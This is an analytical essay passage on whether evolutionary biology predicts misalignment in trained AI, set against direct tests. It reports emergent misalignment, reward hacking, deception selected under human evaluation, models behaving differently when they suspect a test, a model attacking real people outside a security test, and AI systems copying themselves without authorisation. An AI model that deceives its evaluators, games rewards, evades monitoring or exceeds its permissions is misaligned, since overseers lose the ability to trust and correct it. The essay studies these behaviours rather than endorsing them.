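Anyone who wanted correct answers would call the second market a failure, but no part of any agent was working against the agent. The agents also didn't acquire a substitute for what selection rewarded, because the market rewarded being cheaper to run and they became cheaper to run. The example shows what can happen when people set a price that leaves out something they care about.

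A true conflict could conceivably arise within the prompts. If the rewriting model tended to keep or expand a certain phrase, that phrase could spread even if it made its agents slightly less profitable. Each prompt in the experiment had only one parent, so the phrase could not have left its own lineage. Crossover between prompts would allow it to, and the system would then have all four features of a conflict case.

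In other digital populations, such as the programs in Tierra, the agents do their own copying. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes agents that edit and overwrite one another and must spend limited energy to compute and reproduce. These systems have the first three features. But a parasite in Tierra exploits its neighbours rather than a larger whole that contains it. To get something like a body or a colony, researchers would also need groups of programs that compete with other groups.

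### A whole with substitute goals or a part with its own route

The argument from human evolution concerns a mismatch between the goals of the whole organism and the passing on of its genes. When a person uses contraception, for example, all of their genes lose the chance of being passed on, and none gains over the others. The conflict cases are examples of a different kind of failure. When a driver spreads, one gene gains at the expense of the rest, and the animal's goals may not change at all.

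Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network with a mesa-objective a "mesa-optimizer". The term refers to the network itself, and they warn readers not to picture a subagent that emerges inside it. They hoped it would replace an older term, "optimization daemons", which came out of discussions about humans and evolution and which they found misleading and too suggestive of a person.

The two failures also need different remedies. In the maze example, every circuit in the red-seeking agent may contribute to reaching red things, which would leave no defector for a suppressor like *Nmy* to act on. Developers could instead fix the problem by adding mazes with blue doors to the training.

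The added biological cases are therefore mostly evidence about a different question from the one the human case raises. Genomes would contain drivers whether or not training tends to give networks substitute goals, so finding another driver should hardly change our estimate of how often networks acquire such goals. The conflict cases are more relevant to two other possibilities. Circuits inside a network could come to protect themselves from training, or AI systems, as parts of a company or of human society, could spread at the expense of the people around them.

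### Circuits that resist updating

Gradient hacking is the idea that a network, or something in it, could influence how training updates it. An evolutionary biologist who has studied meiosis compares two versions of this idea with biology. In the first, the network as a whole has goals, works out that training might change them and adjusts its behaviour to prevent that. The biologist thinks this is most like cancer, whose cells evade the body's controls. In the second, which is more like drive, some circuits persist simply because they are hard to rewrite. This second version should be more likely when part of the network is shielded from updates, or when disturbing a circuit would raise the loss.

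A poison and its antidote make a useful test of the comparison with drive. Suppose one circuit adds a harmful amount *p* to the network's output and another subtracts an amount *a*, and that the loss is

(*p* − *a*)² + *λ*(*p*² + *a*²)

where *λ* sets a small penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as weight decay. When *p* equals *a*, the harm cancels. Removing only the antidote would then raise the loss by nearly *p*², so the antidote seems indispensable, as it is to sperm that carry the t haplotype. Without the penalty, both slopes are zero and the pair can last indefinitely. With it, each slope is 2*λp*, and the two circuits shrink together. In neither case does the pair spread. The t haplotype gains because its poison disables rival sperm and leaves more eggs for its own, but there are no eggs to win inside a network.

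A part of an AI program has found such a route at least once. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program made of rules of thumb that could modify one another. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to discoveries. Because the rules could also edit the records that determined their worth, one rule ended up listing itself as the discoverer of other rules, which gave it a very high worth. A neural network's weights normally have no access to the calculation of their own slopes.

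The same biologist notes that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, the exchange of segments between chromosomes during meiosis. Recombination keeps changing a gene's partners, so most genes can spread only if they work well in many combinations. It also tends to break up groups of genes that protect one another. Training adjusts each circuit alongside the same neighbours throughout. Dropout, which switches off random units at each step, makes circuits rely less on particular partners but doesn't move them into other networks. Training therefore lacks both a defence against selfish elements and the route by which they reach new lineages.

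All of this is speculative, as the biologist says. The biologist and some colleagues explored the comparison further but did not publish it, partly because it did not seem very relevant to where machine learning was going. Their doubt about its relevance seems justified for ordinary gradient descent. The whole-network version does not require a selfish circuit, and researchers can look for it directly in trained models.

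### One equation for selection and learning

Someone might reply that selection and gradient descent are mathematically the same process. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a single form for both:

Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for the traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force *f* is usually the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight, and the metric **M** scales the response. The bias *b* covers changes such as momentum, and *ξ* is random noise.

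The derivation starts from the first term of the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and a trait. By the definition of a regression slope, this equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. With several traits, the variance becomes **M**, a matrix of variances and covariances. As the population clusters more and more tightly around its average, the regression slope approaches the ordinary slope at that point, and the formula comes to describe the movement of a single set of values. The variance shrinks to zero in this limit, so something else has to set the scale of the movement, which in gradient descent is the step size the programmer chooses.

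For example, if a trait has a variance of 0.04 and relative fitness rises by 0.5 per unit of the trait, selection moves the average by 0.02. Training with a step size of 0.04 also moves a weight by 0.02 if performance rises by 0.5 per unit of the weight. The same equation gives both first steps, but later steps differ because selection reduces the variance. If the variance falls to 0.02, selection moves the average only half as far in the next generation on the same slope, while the step size in training stays at 0.04 until someone changes it.

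Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", not an empirical hypothesis. What happens in a given system depends on what those parts are. Drive appears in the law as a bias in transmission that can outweigh selection on organisms. In gradient descent, the bias is typically momentum or a penalty on large weights, and neither rewards a part of the network for harming the whole.

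Goals don't appear in the law either. While every door in the maze is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things can both follow the law exactly. We therefore can't infer from the law whether training will produce substitute goals.

### Blind selection or domestication

Hendrycks uses a similarly general framework, the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that the resemblance doesn't have to come from reproduction, so web browsers qualify. Rivals copied the features that made Chrome popular, and Internet Explorer died out. AI systems qualify just as easily, and their generations could be far shorter than ours.

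The argument that selection will produce dangerous agents depends on competition. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught, so the second will often earn more. A company that uses only law-abiding agents, or that checks every decision its agents make, falls behind less careful rivals. Hendrycks argues that, over time, the agents that spread will be those that deceive people, seek power and avoid being switched off. This could happen even if no developer wanted selfish agents and some worked hard to build altruistic ones.

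In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich answer that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet many breeds are docile because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. So showing that AI systems meet the conditions is not enough to predict selfishness. The selection must also be blind, meaning that nobody chooses the survivors with a purpose in mind.

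They develop the point with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether something evolves by natural selection with a "Darwinian space", in which a population can be more or less Darwinian on several dimensions. These include how faithfully traits pass to the next generation, how specialised reproduction is, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Textbook natural selection works mostly on small, undirected changes that pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI engineers often make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competing lineages and decide which systems to release.

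Boudry and Friederich consider that last decision the most important. A population is domesticated, in their sense, if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing over many generations would be very dangerous. They doubt that market competition alone would have the same effect, since aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer as customers and regulators demanded it. They also warn that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight.

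Müller and colleagues object that breeders of complex AI systems will be able to judge them only by behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, yet a million uses would produce about ten disasters. They add that a more useful system may be harder to control. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders worked for millennia without knowledge of genetics. That is true, but one vicious dog can do only limited damage, so breeders could tolerate discovering such failures after they happened.

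Deception is a harder problem for the domestication view. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would hide its selfishness from its selectors only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Boudry adds that a gene has "interests" because its future frequency depends on its effects, whereas a deployed model's propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry's point holds for a single deployed copy but is less convincing for a series of versions, because developers may use customers' reactions to decide which behaviour to keep.

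Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a case in which deception spreads even though people keep control. Each program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Programs never return to an earlier design, so evolution follows a branching tree. Fitness need not rise, since each program might design only a worse successor. But Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of faithful copies.

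If fooling the human evaluators adds to fitness, the fittest designs will combine real capability with deception. Suppose an honest program has a capability of 10, and another has a capability of 8 but gains 3 more from misleading its evaluators. If both produce faithful copies and start out equally common, the second will outnumber the first by nearly seven to one after 20 generations. This can happen without any program being selfish beforehand, as long as a design that happens to mislead people is within reach. That answers the charge of circularity well, although the model doesn't show how common such designs are.

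Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for charming an evaluator. But the second market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment also used an objective measure, and its agents ended up wrong 90 percent of the time. The measure has to be hard to fool and also include what people want.

Researchers also disagree about how close AI systems are to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. For copying to lead to evolution, the copies must also have inherited differences that affect how well they spread. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but maintains that today's systems are domesticated. Rana and Singh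 (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators test directly whether a deployed system has become able to evolve, using measurable thresholds.

### Selective breeding and learning within a lifetime

Breeding is also a possible model for training a single network. Developers choose the text and tasks that a network learns from and decide what to reward, much as breeders choose where animals live and which ones reproduce. On this view, we should ask whether a dog behaves as its breeders wanted, rather than whether it tries to maximise its genetic fitness. Most dogs do behave as their breeders wanted. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and seldom attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every weight after each batch of examples,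 while a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to be born.

The comparison with dogs is open to the same objection as other biological cases, since people chose the example because of how it turned out. People repeatedly tried and failed to domesticate species such as the zebra, but lists of domesticated animals leave these species out. Dogs also live under the supervision of a more intelligent species, in conditions much like those in which people bred them, so they tell us little about a trained system that is more capable than its trainers or faces situations unlike its training. And breeders often got the traits they selected for along with unwanted ones, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs.

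Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training should be compared to learning within a lifetime rather than to natural selection. In human evolution, selection slowly changed genomes, and each genome built a brain that learned from scratch. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection takes roughly one step. When a person dies, whatever they learned but didn't pass on through culture is lost. Developers don't train AI systems this way. Some have tried methods with an inner and an outer learning process, but one well-known example used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one, and later work got similar results with almost no inner computation.

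This difference changes how we should read the human case, which is usually described as evolution training people in the ancestral environment and then deploying them in the modern one, where their goals no longer fit. Pope replies that people keep learning throughout their lives, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker are separate training runs of similar systems on different data. The office worker developed a taste for sweets by eating them. If Pope is right, the human case is not an example of what people fear from AI, which is one trained system behaving differently in new conditions.

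Learning in the brain resembles training more closely than natural selection does, since both adjust one network directly, using prediction errors and rewards. The comparison is weakest on control, because genes largely fix what people find rewarding and parents and teachers cannot change this, whereas developers can choose the reward. A person can find cruelty or cheating rewarding even when everyone around them disapproves, but developers can at least try to avoid rewarding the equivalent behaviour in a network.

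The comparison also doesn't make substitute goals unlikely. Many people refuse a drug that they know would feel extremely good, so they don't simply pursue the reward signal that trained them. A person is a whole system whose learned goal differs from its training objective, and is therefore more relevant than any driver or tumour. But billions of people aren't billions of independent cases, because they all inherited the same basic kind of brain and much the same rewards.

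## How much the biological record adds to direct tests of AI models

Researchers could predict how a trained model will behave by comparing it with genomes, dogs, human brains or earlier language models, each of which has a different record. They can also test the model itself. The biological cases are useful for prediction only if they change what researchers would predict from those tests alone.

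### The reference class problem

An estimate of probability can depend on the class we choose, which is known as the reference class problem. By Compton and colleagues' figures, a zoo ferret's chance of having a tumour at death is about 9 percent if we class it as a vertebrate, 15 percent as a mammal and 63 percent as a ferret.

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for accounts that define probability as frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that other accounts face it as well, or avoid it only by leaving it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions. Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. There is one probability of a tumour given that the animal is a mammal and another given that it is a ferret, so we need not ask which is the true one. But Hájek concedes that we still have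 to decide which to act on.

This is easy for the ferret, because pathologists have examined many ferrets. It is much harder for an AI model more capable than any before it, because the class it fits best has no earlier members and the larger classes mix very different things. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case.

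### Predicting a new class from several old ones

We could use several classes instead of one and allow for how much they differ. Medical researchers do this in a random-effects meta-analysis, which combines studies on the assumption that their true results vary around a common average. Researchers usually report the average and its uncertainty. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) argues that they should also report a prediction interval, the range in which the true result of a new study is likely to fall.

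The two ranges can lead to different conclusions. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. They estimated that these people did worse than healthy people by an average of between 0.19 and 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so the next study could involve a group with no deficit.

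When the spread between studies is known, the interval given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* is

average ± *z* × √(*τ*² + SE²)

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true results, SE is the standard error of the average, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

To apply this to biology, suppose each class of system has its own rate of mismatch. We convert a rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 20 percent becomes −1.39. Suppose also that the classes have a standard deviation of 1.5 on this scale, and that we know each class's own rate exactly. With *k* classes, the standard error of the average is 1.5/√*k*, and the standard deviation for a new class is

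1.5 × √(1 + 1/*k*)

If the average rate is 50 percent, the predictions are:

| Old classes | Standard deviation for a new class | 95 percent range for its rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.5% to 98.5% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 2.7% to 97.3% |
| 4 | 1.68 | 3.6% to 96.4% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 4.4% to 95.6% |
| Infinitely many | 1.50 | 5.0% to 95.0% |

Even with data on infinitely many classes, the range for a new class would still be 5 to 95 percent, because we would know the average exactly but the classes would differ from each other as much as before. More instances within the old classes change nothing, since we already know those rates, and they would help very little even if we didn't. If we had observed only 16 systems in each of four classes, half of them mismatched, the standard deviation for a new class would be about 1.70. A million more tumours, driving genes and laying workers could reduce it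 to 1.68 at best.

The value of 1.5 is an assumption, and estimating it from so few classes would add more uncertainty. When the value is estimated, Higgins and colleagues replace *z* with a larger number from the *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. For four classes this number is 4.30, and the range would run from below 0.1 percent to above 99.9 percent. The method needs at least three classes, so the human case alone cannot produce such an interval.

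### Whether AI is exchangeable with the biological classes

All of these ranges assume that AI is exchangeable with the biological classes, meaning that before seeing any results, we would have no reason to expect a higher rate in one class than in another. According to Higgins and colleagues, this assumption is inappropriate if we believe that some known feature affects the results. An obvious candidate is that genes, cells and workers can spread by a route other than the success of the whole, while circuits in an ordinary network almost never can.

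Researchers can sometimes adjust for such a feature and treat the remaining differences as exchangeable. To estimate the adjustment, they would need classes with and without the feature. Every conflict case has it, so any correction for AI would have to come from outside the biological record.

Writers also choose cases for the conflicts they contain, so adding more classes makes the estimated average more precise but leaves it too high.

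### The argument for dropping the analogy

The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the biological record no longer matters much. By comparison, most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. It would be absurd to use that statistic to show that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million, because almost any direct evidence about that war is better. The essay grants that evolution may have been a reasonable part of a forecast about AI in 2005. But researchers can now observe how trained models respond to unfamiliar inputs, and the essay considers even poor evidence of this kind much better than the analogy with evolution. It accepts the human case only as an existence proof.

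Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations outside its training data, yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares cite some direct evidence, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so they do not support the claim that training produces alien drives.

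Direct evidence can far outweigh the analogy. Suppose a model fails 20 out of 100 trials. Its log-odds of failure are −1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. Independent estimates are usually combined by weighting each by one over its variance, which gives the test a weight of 16. The estimate from four biological classes gets 1/1.68², or about 0.35, which is 2 percent of the total. Even an estimate from infinitely many classes would get less than 3 percent. The essay is therefore right if the test measures what we want to know.

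### Training on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-known set of direct experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw but no comment or warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks.

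Its behaviour also changed in ways unrelated to code. On a set of eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues then varied the training to look for the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and they suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters. Biologists cannot rerun human evolution with one factor changed, so they have no comparable way to separate causes in the human case.

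Other kinds of data have similar effects. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers from a model trained on number sequences. Another model had produced the sequences under instructions to be evil, but the training data left those instructions out. Some sequences contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version, which removes such numbers and takes the sequences from a model already made misaligned by training on insecure code. Training on the remaining data could still cause misalignment.

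Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, is closer to what happens in ordinary training. The School of Reward Hacks dataset has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). In its coding tasks, a model can cheat by writing the expected test results directly into the program. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that training on reward hacks can produce emergent misalignment even without harmful content, though the effect was weak or absent in two of the smaller models.

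The experiments show that training on a narrow objective can change behaviour far outside it, which is part of what the argument from evolution predicts. They do not quite demonstrate a learned goal, because they don't show a network competently pursuing a substitute for its training objective. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", unlike that of the maze agent that heads for red objects.

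### How much the results vary

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, then tried 12 models with openly available weights. They used 240 unfinished sentences and trained each model twice from different random starting conditions. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times.

The choice of questions also greatly affects the result. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20 percent on those questions but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The difference is about 1.4 on the log-odds scale, nearly as large as the spread assumed above between whole classes of biological systems. Direct tests can use selective examples too, but researchers can write a broader set of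 questions and run the model again.

The two teams disagree about how well stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill at the task. Betley and colleagues tracked a model with 32 billion parameters and concluded that skill and misalignment develop too closely together for early stopping to be a simple fix. The teams used different models and measures, so both could be right about the models they studied.

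According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minder and colleagues object more generally that narrow training data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tried such mixtures with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that they made misalignment harder to find without removing it. The model looked aligned on standard tests whatever the share of insecure code in the mixture. But it gave misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding, and it gave more of them when that share was larger.

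### Stronger models

Yudkowsky and Soares think tests of present models provide little evidence about the goals future ones will have. In passages that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers keep training a chatbot until it sounds friendly. They also argue that developers can test their methods only before an AI system is able to resist correction, but need those methods to work afterward.

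Barnett and colleagues illustrate the first point with a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague could be kind or could be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the poisoning explanation is implausible. On the second point, they expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which developers can notice and correct problems.

Results change between models. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models, so tests on those would not have predicted the 20 percent rate in GPT-4o. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 raised the log-odds by another 1.4. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists among its limitations the possibility that models' tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

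If Barnett and colleagues are right that progress is gradual, past steps from one model to the next are a much closer reference class for the next step than anything in biology. Developers can check how well tests of each model predicted the behaviour of its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people could still correct the model during all of these steps, and that the first step after they no longer can will be different. So this dispute also depends on whether past steps are exchangeable with a future one.

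### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

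In the worst case, this could make a test almost useless. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20 percent of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96 percent of test runs, it will misbehave in only 0.8 percent of them, and a developer who runs 100 tests has a 45 percent chance of seeing no failures. But a model may consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the true distortion may be much smaller.

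Anthropic has looked for signs that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that readings of the network's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and in 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of tests explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better.

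Awareness of a test can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through the software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because a model with bad aims might behave well too.

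### Biology where direct tests are weak

We can add these doubts to the earlier calculation as an error, with some standard deviation, between the test result and the behaviour we care about. The two may differ because the model will be stronger than the one tested, or because the situation will be real rather than a test. This error gives the direct test less weight and the four biological classes more. The last column adds an error of 2 to the biological estimate, in case AI is not exchangeable with those classes.

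| Error in carrying over the test result | Biology's share of the weight | Share with an extra error in the biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| 1.4 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 76% | 57% |

An error of 1.4 matches the change between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a substantial error is realistic, and direct evidence may not always outweigh the analogy. But when biology gets most of the weight, the two sources together provide little information. In the bottom row, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5, even if AI is exchangeable with the biological classes. For an average rate of 50 percent, that again means a range of roughly 5 to 95 percent.

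The last column is also the more plausible one, because most of the reasons GPT-4o is a poor guide to a much stronger language model apply even more to a honey bee. An exception would be a feature that future AI systems share with organisms but present AI systems lack. For example, if AI systems began to copy themselves outside human control, and the copies inherited differences in how well they spread, the conflict cases could become a better guide to some of their behaviour than tests of today's chatbots.

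The table also gives the biological evidence too much weight, because it treats the rate at which parts defect as if it were the rate at which substitute goals arise. Humans are the only example of substitute goals that the argument from evolution has.

### Hypotheses and frequencies

Biology can also suggest what to test, which requires much weaker evidence than estimating a frequency. A frequency estimate requires cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, some allowance for shared ancestry and lost lineages, and a reason to think AI systems belong in the same group as those cases. One well-understood case is enough to suggest a hypothesis, even if a writer picked it because it was extreme.

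Worker policing in honey bees shows that good behaviour under enforcement can hide a strong tendency to defect without it. Workers rarely try to lay eggs while policing continues, but many do in queenless colonies. This suggests comparing how an AI model behaves when it has reason to expect monitoring with how it behaves when it does not. The size of the difference in honey bees cannot be used to estimate its size in a language model.

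Geneticists found some hidden drivers only by crossing flies from different populations, which separated the drivers from their usual suppressors. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing its surroundings, as *Conditional misalignment* did by mentioning coding in the instructions. Soares's example of Oreos and Doritos suggests a third comparison, between a model with few ways to change its environment and the same model with many.

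These suggestions are useful only if researchers would not have thought of them anyway, and often they would have. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes that nobody needs evolution to state the basic worry, and the maze with red doors already illustrates it. Direct experiments also produce surprises, such as Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code affected answers to unrelated questions. It is hard to think of a biological case that would have led anyone to look for that effect.
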